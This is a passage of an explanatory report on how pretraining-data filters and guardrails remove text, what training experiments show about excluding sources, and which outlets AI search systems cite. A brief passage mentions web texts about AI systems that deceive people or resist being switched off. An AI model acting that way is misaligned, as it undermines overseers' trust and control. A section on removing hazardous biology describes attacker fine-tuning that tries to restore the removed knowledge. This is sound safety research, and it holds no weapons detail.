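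The problem persists wherever the list is still used. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a test in which the list rejected about half the pages in one corpus because they discussed sexual selection, the biological theory of competition for mates.

Filtering by website can be harsher than filtering by page. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rule that blocks a site if more than a small share of its pages contain a banned expression. The researchers say they preferred blocking too much to blocking too little, and admit that their blocklist includes many harmless sites.

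*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus whose makers found a better way to handle doubtful text. They moved 2.9 million documents with high toxicity scores into a separate part of the published dataset and kept 372 million for training. Anyone can read the rejected documents, at least those from this step, and argue that one of them belongs in the main corpus.

Quality classifiers have meanwhile become more important, and they also favour some kinds of text over others. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 gave lower scores to pages labelled African American English than to pages labelled White Mainstream English. The African American English pages were about a third shorter on average, which could explain some of the gap, since classifiers tend to strongly favour long documents. In an experiment for *Gaperon* (2025), researchers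 hid questions from standard AI tests among nearly 100,000 web documents. The classifier from DCLM, a widely used open corpus, ranked every question from two of the tests, on general knowledge and school mathematics, in the top 5%, so its measure of quality evidently favours text that reads like an exam.

The pages that pass also don't necessarily resemble the good examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that these classifiers help mainly by discarding bad text. That is a reasonable goal for a filter, but it gives a developer little basis for claiming that a rejected page was worse than an accepted one when both scored near the threshold.

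Quality classifiers also remove far more than word lists. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied several filters to mentions of named people in ordinary Common Crawl text. The C4 word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions, depending on the group, and affected women more than men. Two GPT-3-style classifiers removed between 11% and 45%, and affected men more. The classifier trained on Wikipedia let through over 90% of the sentences that other filters had marked as harmful, so it could not replace a safety filter.

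Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Google's report on its Gemma model, for example, says only that the company used rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content", which is too little detail for an outsider to rebuild the filter.

### Four filters and three guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit of filters meant to remove harmful text. They took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and selected sentences that mentioned a gender identity, a nationality or a named person.

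The audit covered four filters: the C4 word list, the Hatebase list of slurs, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also covered three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers during use. Guardrails don't affect the training corpus, but they can suppress a subject that the filters have already made less common there.

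These are the percentages of sentences that each system flagged:

| Sentences mentioning | C4 word list | Hatebase | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
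| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

HateBERT flagged under 1% of every group. The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people, and women more often than men. Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people.

The researchers calculated the rates in the table on 72,659 sentences that they say at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the table doesn't show that the C4 list removes half of everything written about cisgender people. In the earlier study of unselected text, the same list caught only a few percent of mentions. The published rates also don't quite fit the researchers' description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for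 each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The gap between two groups is therefore more informative than either group's rate alone, though it still needs to be measured again on unselected sentences.

The 99.3% rate for Central America is the most extreme result and probably the least reliable. Only 9,975 sentences mentioned any region, and the researchers don't describe removing duplicates, so a batch of near-identical adult advertisements could have produced it. Among the other regions, the C4 list flagged 43.4% of sentences that mentioned Southern Asia and 70% of those that mentioned Australia or New Zealand, so the rates don't divide simply between Western and non-Western regions.

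Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails had flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence explaining how doctors examine warts as toxic, and the students kept it. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, and the next most common was that it expressed a political viewpoint.

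These percentages don't apply to flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two students agreed with each other 85% of the time, but they came from one university programme and can't represent everyone with a stake in the matter. Some of their choices are debatable. They kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad for the sake of sex workers' visibility but marked one promoting webcam performers for removal as sexualised commodification, whereas a developer might remove both as spam.

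The students judged sentences instead of documents, which can understate or overstate the loss of useful text. The C4 list drops a whole page for one word, so a long, useful article is at greater risk than any of its sentences. But a harmless sentence can also come from a page of little value.

The audit also covers only filters that anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use better or worse filters, or the same ones with different thresholds. They could settle this by running the same test on their own filters and publishing the rates.

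### Thirty million appeals

Any filter for the web will make mistakes, and an owner might reasonably want a person to look at one. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1% of three billion pages, about the size of one Common Crawl release, and a reviewer needs twenty minutes for each appeal:

- 1% of 3,000,000,000 pages is 30,000,000 pages.
- At twenty minutes each, they take 10,000,000 hours.
- At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about 5,900 people working for a year.

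DOAJ's staff recorded 50,367 rejections in eleven and a half years. A single monthly crawl would produce about 600 times as many cases.

Most owners wouldn't appeal. If one in a hundred did, 59 reviewers could handle the work, and a large AI company could easily afford them. But owners of correctly removed pages would appeal too. If the filter had correctly rejected 1.5 billion pages and one in a hundred of their owners appealed, the company would need another 2,900 reviewers. Spammers may well appeal more often, since they have money at stake and can submit the form automatically.

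Reviewing the rule takes much less work. One person could check 2,000 randomly chosen removed pages in about five months, spending twenty minutes on each. If 10% had been removed by mistake, the true share among all removed pages would probably be between 8.7% and 11.3%. That margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the web. Changing the rule would then restore every page it had wrongly removed the next time the developer built a corpus, including pages whose owners had never heard of the filter.

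However, a simple random sample can miss harm to a small group. According to Deas and colleagues' counts, pages labelled African American English made up about 0.6% of what the C4 list removed, so a sample of 2,000 removed pages would contain about eleven such pages. An auditor who wants to compare groups has to draw a separate sample from each and find judges who know the dialect or the subject.

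Sampling also doesn't show the newspaper that owns the pool story whether its page was wrongly removed, because a rule can work well on average and still be wrong about one page. The newspaper may have evidence that isn't on the page, such as its record of corrections. A developer could let owners look up their sites and report mistakes, group the reports by site and by rule, and sample most heavily from the sites and rules that draw the most complaints. One reviewer could then settle thousands of similar cases with one decision. The developer would first have to record which rule removed each page and let owners see that record.

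## Training experiments: what including or excluding a source changes

An audit can show whose pages a filter removes, but not whether removing them makes a model better or worse. To find out, researchers train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered corpus. They keep everything else the same, including the models' design, the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the training settings. They then run the same tests on both models, and any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the filter.

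Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, fixed the training recipe and varied only the data. Comparing released models wouldn't isolate the effect of the filter, because those models also differ in size, design and length of training. The team drew on 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, ran 416 baseline experiments and scored models on up to 53 tasks.

Removing duplicate pages can discard the better text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the FineWeb team worked backwards from the newest Common Crawl release, dropping any page that resembled one they already had. This removed about 90% of the text in a release from 2013. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from that release and another on the text they had dropped, after removing the duplicates within the dropped text. The model trained on the dropped text did better.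 The kept pages had more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend to stay online and so had turned up in later releases too. The team switched to removing duplicates within each release separately.

### Removing one kind of text at a time

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early, large set of these experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and of the Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on up to 30 question sets.

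The toxicity filter used Perspective, a tool that scores text for insults, profanity and threats. Removing the most toxic 24% of C4 lowered the average question-answering score by 2.0%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%, though some of the loss may come from having less text. The filtered models produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. The model that recognised it best was trained on a corpus with some of the least toxic pages removed. A company that wants a model to moderate comments may therefore need to keep toxic pages that other developers remove.

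Filtering with the quality classifier, which Google had used for its PaLM model, raised the models' scores even though it shrank the corpus. Removing the lowest-rated 9% of C4 improved the average score by 2.5%, and removing 54% still improved it by 0.7%. But the classifier's ratings did not reliably predict which subjects would benefit. Scores on academic and biomedical questions gained the most from the mildest filter, although the classifier ranks such writing among the lowest in quality. It ranks books highly, yet scores on questions about books fell at every threshold. The quality filter also made the models produce more toxic text.

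The researchers then removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile:

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score | Change on a related set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | Web: −6.2% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | Books: +1.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4% | Web: −4.1% |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2% | Biomedical: −5.8% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | Wikipedia: −1.3% |
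| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | Academic: +2.2% |

Removing the academic papers slightly raised the score on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. The researchers think the open web covers so many academic topics that most of the relevant information remains without the papers. If news works the same way, a corpus without a newspaper's articles may still contain many of the facts they reported, because other sites repeat them, as the aggregator did when it copied the swimming pool story.

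Each row comes from a single model, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse a change of 0.3%. The larger effects, such as those for Common Crawl and for PubMed on biomedical questions, are more believable. Longpre and colleagues also kept each source at its natural size, and Wikipedia might have mattered more if it had made up more than 2% of the text.

The date of a corpus also matters. Models trained on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 did worse when tested on material from other years, losing about 0.4 points on average for each year of difference and 0.6 to 0.7 on news. Fine-tuning on material from the test year didn't remove the gap. So when a newspaper starts refusing crawlers, old crawls only partly make up for the missing new articles, even if they contain its whole archive up to that day.

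### Whoever picks the benchmark picks the sources

Researchers judge filters by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. MMLU has exam questions on 57 subjects, ARC has school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. No filter gives the best results on all of them.

Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu by using a classifier to select educational pages from FineWeb. A language model graded 460,000 example pages for the classifier, with instructions to focus on knowledge at primary and middle-school level. The researchers kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on FineWeb. They chose the classifier's cut-off score as a compromise between benchmarks like these and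 others such as HellaSwag. Compared with FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu has a smaller share of pages about business and law, entertainment, and travel and property.

Li and colleagues chose different examples of good text for their own corpus, DCLM. They used sample instructions with answers, and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and kept the 10% of pages that scored highest. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, compared the two corpora by training identical models on 350 billion tokens from each, and on mixtures of both:

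| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu score higher than those trained on DCLM on the three school-like tests, but lower on the three about everyday life. A developer who looked only at the school-like tests would adopt FineWeb-Edu and exclude many conversational pages without deciding that conversation was worthless.

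*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes this hidden choice explicit. The researchers, most of them at Apple, ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from a benchmark and trained models on the top 10%. Models trained to target a single benchmark each came first or tied for first on it, but often did much worse on others. The model targeting HellaSwag scored 61.5 on it but 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gets 25. The model targeting MMLU scored 53.0 on it but only 50.8 on HellaSwag.

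Selecting training data to target ten common benchmarks at once produced a model that averaged 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for a model trained with DCLM's filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted model did worse, averaging 44.2 compared with 46.3 for the DCLM model.

DCLM's filter and two versions of the benchmark method had only 19% of their top pages in common. DCLM's filter and the version aimed at the 39 other benchmarks shared 32% of their selections, yet produced models with nearly identical average scores. Many pages that one filter rejected were therefore in a corpus that worked about as well. Even if a developer's filter improved its model, that doesn't show that any particular page had to be excluded.

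Developers also use benchmarks to choose rules that look purely technical. FineWeb's punctuation rule removes pages where 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation, because such pages were more common in the worse of two versions of the 2013 crawl. Penedo and colleagues tested this rule and 15 others, and kept the three that most improved the average benchmark score. Together, the three removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average by about 1%. A council agenda made up of short items without full stops could fail the punctuation rule. The researchers used eight benchmarks, chosen because small models' scores on them were steady and better than chance. None of the eight tests knowledge of a particular town council, so a filter could remove every such agenda without lowering the score.

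### Removing hazardous biology

Some developers exclude text to keep a model from learning what is in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on dual-use biology, research that could help with medicine or biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify these models and remove safeguards that a developer added after training.

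The researchers compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology papers and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared nearly half of them, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. This suggests that the stricter filter also removed a lot of harmless science. The researchers had chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

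The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. The usual test of this knowledge was easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested whether a model assigned a high probability to the right answer without being shown the alternatives. On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no clear loss on general benchmarks, including one covering the MMLU subjects outside biology. These benchmarks are coarse, though, and the researchers acknowledge that removing so much text could change a model in ways the tests don't detect.

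The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. An attacker could train for longer, but would need a good collection of hazardous text.

The filter made much less difference when the models could read the relevant text while answering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Removing a paper from the training corpus therefore achieves little if users can still find it through the retrieval index. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, blocked many of these answers, but no defence held when models were both trained further and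 given the text.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. The researchers suggest that the company could leave dual-use research out of the corpus and let only trusted users retrieve it. The company could then withdraw a user's access without retraining the model.

### Facts, behaviour and text about AI

Removing text has been less successful at changing how a model behaves. Two other teams trained models without toxic or otherwise harmful text, then gave them ordinary safety training. Some of these models were easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on the unfiltered text. Both teams suspected that a model has to learn about bad behaviour to avoid it.

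O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation holds for tendencies but not for precise facts. A detail of virology appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime don't depend on any particular document. This hypothesis fits several experiments, but the team did not test it directly.

Web corpora contain research papers, news stories and novels about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment doesn't show that removing this material would help. Their hypothesis distinguishes facts from tendencies such as following a particular set of principles, and honesty looks more like a principle than like a detail of virology. Longpre and colleagues' models got worse at recognising toxic text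 when they had seen less of it, and a model that has read little about deceptive AI might similarly be worse at spotting deception by another model.

A developer could instead add text it wants the model to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. An earlier proof of concept from Anthropic had worked, but in this experiment the false papers added no convincing protection beyond filtering, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the papers didn't form a coherent set of false beliefs. Invented accounts of well-behaved AI would teach conduct instead of facts, so this failure is only weak evidence against using them.

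### Larger models and later training

Penedo and colleagues tested individual filters on about 28 billion tokens. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra, at least 350 times as many. Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to training at that scale.

Data-selection experiments on small models predict results for larger ones over a limited range. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes and found that results from models of 2.8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with those at 6.9 billion. Models of about 400 million parameters gave a correlation of 0.84. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence for transfer across model sizes as limited, and the best filtering threshold seems to change with scale. In the Apple experiments, small models did best on the top 3% of pages, while the projected best share for a model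 with 1,000 times as much computing was 30%. A developer that copies a strict threshold from a small experiment may therefore exclude pages that would have helped its large model.

Fine-tuning could also reduce the effects of a filter. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares fine-tuned one-billion-parameter models that were pretrained on RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. Their average scores differed by less than one point in each of four categories, and the proportion of computer code in the corpus mattered more. Scores after fine-tuning alone can't show whether it narrowed a larger gap. Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned all their models before testing them, but still found differences of several percent, and the missing biology was hard to restore. Fine-tuning may reduce small differences in general ability without supplying knowledge that the corpus never contained.

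### Filters are not publisher lists

None of these experiments compared a corpus with and without a list of named publishers, such as the news sites that NewsGuard scores poorly or those that Wikipedia's editors have deprecated. The tests of Wikipedia and PubMed come closest, but each removed one huge collection. *Organize the Web* (2025) mentions a study that used 90 existing models to rank almost 10,000 web domains. A domain ranked highly if models that predicted its text better also tended to score higher on benchmarks. This produces a list of sources based on benchmark performance rather than anyone's assessment of the publishers' accuracy.

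Li and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a good reputation makes a source good for training. Keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered their main score from 27.5 to 26.1. The pages were already in Common Crawl, so this doesn't test how its crawler ranks websites. They also found people's judgements of quality to be of limited use in identifying good training text. Adding Wikipedia, books, research papers and other respected sources to C4 raised the score by 2.2 points, but adding them to the heavily filtered DCLM corpus lowered it by 1.2. The value of these sources therefore depended on what else was in the corpus. All these scores come from general benchmarks, however, so they may not show whether a list of reliable news sites improves accuracy about the news, as it is meant to.

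A proper test of a list of news-site ratings would need at least three corpora. The first would contain all the available news sites, the second would leave out those with low ratings, and the third would leave out the same amount of text from news sites chosen at random. The third corpus would let researchers tell whether a change came from the ratings or from having less news. They would have to train several models on each corpus and ask them about real events and known false stories. If the models trained without the low-rated sites repeated fewer falsehoods than the models trained without the randomly chosen text, that would justify using the list.

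Even that experiment couldn't show whether a developer was right to exclude one regional newspaper. Removing all of Wikipedia changed Longpre and colleagues' average by only 0.3%, which could be chance, and a single local paper has far less text. Its absence would probably show only in answers to questions about the paper's town, such as whether the council closed the pool.

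## Audits of AI search: which sources get cited

A model that never learned whether a town council closed its swimming pool can still answer correctly if it searches the web and finds the local newspaper's report. Whether it links to the newspaper depends on a series of choices, and outsiders usually see only the result.

### How an answer gets its links

AI search systems don't search the web for every question. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found no links in 82% of answers from xAI's Grok and 38% of those from Google's Gemini, perhaps because these systems rely more on what they learned in training. Whether an answer shows sources can also depend on its subject. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, report that Google's AI Overviews showed sources in only half of answers on Covid, compared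 with 92% of those on other subjects, though the study had just 74 Covid queries.

If the system does search, it often splits the question into narrower ones. "Is the town pool shutting?" might become one search for the pool's name and another for the council's minutes. The search supplier then ranks the matching pages, and the model selects which of them to link to. The newspaper can fail to be cited because its headline doesn't match these searches, or because the model links to an aggregator that has the same facts.

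Splitting the question may explain why AI answers overlap so little with ordinary search results. For the same query, ChatGPT cited on average 4% of the domains on Bing's first page and 12% of those on Google's, even though Zhang and colleagues describe ChatGPT as relying on Bing. Perplexity cited 41% of the domains on Google's first page. AI answers also contained fewer links, with an average of 4.3 compared with 10.3 on a results page. When a domain appeared in both places, its most common position in the ordinary results was first, so a high rank seems to help a site get cited but doesn't guarantee it.

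### Four audits

The four audits collected their data in different ways. For *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) used conversations from AI Search Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Zhang and colleagues entered trending American search terms and related questions into AI systems and ordinary search engines. Aral and colleagues simulated identical Google searches from around the world. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text.

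| Audit | AI systems | Queries | Dates | Comparison with ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity | 24,069 conversations | March to May 2025 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot, Google's AI Mode | 55,936 | Search terms from July and August 2025; published that December | Google and Bing |
| Aral and colleagues | Google's AI Overviews | 11,372, in up to 243 countries | October 2024 to November 2025 | Google |
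| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 712 | Published May 2026 | None |

Aral and colleagues report 24,000 queries in their main text, apparently because they ran about 12,000 in each of two years. Their supplement lists 11,372 distinct queries, all in English, even for countries where few people search in English. Companies have since updated the products examined in all four audits.

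### A few big outlets or a long tail

Yang looked only at news, which made up 9% of the 366,087 links in the data:

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News links going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Links to left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Links to right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
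| Links to high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news links. Models from the same company cited similar outlets, but models from different companies often didn't, so a newspaper's visibility depends a good deal on which AI product its readers use.

The Gini index measures how unequally a system distributes its links. If a system cites U outlets, xᵢ is the number of links to outlet i, and x̄ is the average number per outlet, then

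G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

An index of 0 means that every cited outlet got the same number of links, and an index near 1 means that a few outlets got nearly all of them. The index leaves out outlets with no links, which can make it misleading. Suppose one system links to two national papers five times each, which gives it an index of 0. A second system does the same and also links once to each of eight local papers. Its index is 0.36, so it looks less equal, although it is the only one that cites local papers. The same effect explains why Perplexity has a higher index than Google in Yang's data, despite citing more outlets and giving its top 20 a smaller share of links.

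Two of the audits seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI search is less concentrated than ordinary search. All six AI systems had lower Gini indices than Google and Bing, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini and Grok compared with both search engines, and for ChatGPT compared with Google. Gemini and Grok also gave the fewest links, which the researchers suspect may explain these two systems' results.

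Aral and colleagues conclude the opposite. They found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 busiest domains and less often to smaller ones. Both findings could be right, since a system can divide its links fairly evenly among famous sites. The studies also covered different products, as Zhang's team tested AI Mode and not AI Overviews. Zhang's team found that the popularity of cited sites varied widely between systems. In a ranking of websites by traffic, the median domain that ChatGPT cited was 713th, close to Google's 746th, while Copilot's was 3,912th.

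Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the 25 most-linked domains received 23.8% of all links, with Wikipedia first, while 59.1% of domains received only one link each. Few news outlets made the top 25. A regional newspaper has some chance of being linked under such a system, but probably not regularly.

### Reliability and political lean

By Yang's measure, about 90% or more of the news links went to high-quality outlets. Yang also reports a "pronounced liberal bias". Left-leaning outlets got many times more links than right-leaning ones, but centrist outlets got most of the links (73% to 85%), and few of the questions were about politics.

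The measure of lean is also odd for a worldwide web, because it depends on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's pages on Twitter. By this standard the Chinese portal Sina, the Russian business site RBC and Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, count as left-leaning. The measure is good evidence of who reads an outlet in America, but weaker evidence of what the outlet publishes.

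Zhang and colleagues used a different measure and found that all six AI systems, as well as Google and Bing, leaned left on average. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to fewer left-leaning outlets, and more centrist and right-leaning ones, than Google's ordinary results. These results are compatible, because a system can lean left but less so than Google. Yang describes an earlier study, with over 80,000 queries across eleven countries, that also found an AI search tool slightly less left-leaning than Google News.

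Audits disagree in a similar way about the reliability of cited sources. A system can send nine in ten news links to good outlets and still do worse than ordinary search, as AI Overviews did in the audit by Aral and colleagues. However, they grouped outlets of "medium" credibility with those of "low" credibility, so a newspaper that is vague about its ownership counts the same as a site promoting conspiracy theories. The published comparison doesn't show which kind AI Overviews cited more.

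Users don't seem to put much pressure on companies to cite better sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user chose a winner, Yang found no significant link between the user's choice and the quality or political lean of the outlets, though users tended to choose longer answers.

### Measuring one list with another

Two of the audits depend on Media Bias/Fact Check, a private website that rates more than 9,200 media sources. Aral and colleagues could match only 18.7% of AI Overviews' references and 20.8% of the ordinary results to a rating. Zhang and colleagues matched from 9% of domains for Bing to 29% for ChatGPT. Many of the unmatched sites were presumably not news sites, but small and foreign publishers are also likely to be missing from the ratings. An audit that leaves them out can't show whether AI systems treat them fairly.

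A few large sites can also dominate the rated citations. In Zhang's data, Wikipedia accounted for nearly a third of them, and its score was slightly below the midpoint. Gemini had the lowest credibility of any system, but 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia. Bing had the highest, largely because 28% of its rated citations were to bing.com and 9% to cambridge.org. The gap between Bing and Gemini is therefore very weak evidence of how well either one chooses news.

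The ratings measure more than accuracy. As Aral and colleagues explain, failed fact checks count for 40% of an outlet's factual rating, sourcing and transparency for 25% each, and one-sidedness for 10%. An accurate but partisan outlet therefore loses marks for credibility, so the measures of reliability and lean aren't fully independent. About half the ratings in Zhang's data had no numerical score, so the researchers used the category average. They had people check samples from two of their other label sources, but not from Media Bias/Fact Check, reasoning that trained reviewers had already produced its ratings.

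Yang's quality scores cover much more of the material, 80.8% of news links, because they combine several lists and apply only to news. The lists include Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. Microsoft's Copilot has had access to NewsGuard's ratings, so an audit of Copilot with these scores would partly measure whether Microsoft uses the same list as the auditor. The scores are also crude because they give each domain a single rating. Google's most-cited news domain, indiatimes.com, counts as low quality, but it hosts several publications, including *The Times of India*.

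If Media Bias/Fact Check rates one side of politics more harshly, every study that relies on it will repeat the error, including those on Wikipedia's citations and on which news sites refuse crawlers, so their agreement wouldn't be independent confirmation. Auditors could instead take a random sample of cited pages, hide the publishers' names and have people check the claims. They would also need to check the answers, because AI search can summarize a good source inaccurately. A 2025 audit of medical answers, cited by Aral and colleagues, found that the linked sources didn't fully support 50% to 90% of the statements.

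### Pages written by machines

Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 pages that the four systems cited. The detector, Pangram, flagged about 16% of those as AI-written. The rates varied widely:

| System | Cited pages flagged as AI-written | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | 0.492 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 0.595 |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 0.563 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 0.648 |

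ChatGPT's rate of 765 flagged pages out of 10,453 cited is probably an underestimate, because the total includes pages the researchers couldn't read.

The researchers tested Pangram beforehand. It correctly identified 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models, but missed about 30% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. The researchers therefore treat 16% as a lower bound, although they couldn't confirm that all 105 articles were AI-written. They also couldn't confirm that the flagged pages were AI-written. They checked 200 of those pages for a statement about AI use and found none.

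Machine-written text isn't necessarily wrong, and some of the flagged pages were on government sites and in a public archive of medical papers. The systems also cited 28 flagged pages from factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that it isn't perfect. These citations are more worrying because a reader who follows one to check an AI's answer finds another AI's answer.

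Copilot distributed its links most evenly and had the highest share of machine-written pages, while ChatGPT's links were the most concentrated and had the lowest reported share. Four systems are too few to establish a pattern, but only 2.9% of the pages flagged as machine-written came from the 25 most-cited domains. Aral and colleagues want companies to set diversity targets so that answers rely less on large sites. That could help regional newspapers, but it would also help machine-written sites unless the system can tell them apart.

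### Licences, lawsuits and retractions

OpenAI had announced content deals with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Axios and *Time* before Yang's data begin. These four outlets together received 29.8% of OpenAI's news links. The Associated Press received 2.0% of Google's and 0.9% of Perplexity's, and the other three weren't among either company's top 20 news sources. *The New York Times*, which has sued OpenAI, was in Perplexity's top 20 but not in OpenAI's.

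This looks like an effect of licensing, but Yang didn't test for one. OpenAI may rank its partners higher, or it may be able to read their articles when other publishers block its crawlers. It may also have signed deals with the outlets it found most useful. Reuters and the Associated Press are news agencies whose reports other outlets reprint, so a system that looks for the original source would favour them even without a deal. Zhang and colleagues later found that ChatGPT still cited both more prominently than Google or Bing did. A better test would measure how an outlet's share of links changes after it signs, and compare that with the change for similar outlets that didn't sign.

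None of the four audits checked whether the cited papers had been retracted, so they can't show how often AI answers draw on retracted research. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the second and third most-cited domains were PubMed Central, the free archive of biomedical papers, and Elsevier's ScienceDirect. Both keep retracted papers online with a notice attached, but a system that retrieves only a passage from the middle of a paper could miss the notice.

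About one in nine health questions in that audit got an answer without links, which suggests that the model relied on its training and could repeat a finding that was retracted later. Researchers could test answers from both search and training by asking about findings from papers retracted on known dates, with search switched on and then off, and counting how often the answers mention the retraction.

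### What a site can do if it is left out

When someone at Google penalises a site in Google Search, for spam for instance, Google calls this a manual action and notifies the owner through Search Console, its free tool for site owners. The owner can then fix the problem and ask for reconsideration. But software produces most low rankings, and site owners can't ask for an individual review of those.

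Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is now making parts of this procedure compulsory. Businesses had told the CMA that Google changed its rankings without enough notice and gave them no effective way to raise concerns. Google (2026) answered that it designs its rankings to show the most relevant, highest-quality results. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* (CR stands for "conduct requirement") takes effect on December 17, 2026. It covers unpaid results shown to people in the UK, including those within AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must:

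- use objective criteria, and ignore whether a publisher advertises with it, has a contract with it or has opted out of its AI features;
- give 30 business days' public notice of changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 for other significant changes that it can explain;
- give a substantive answer to reconsideration requests about manual actions;
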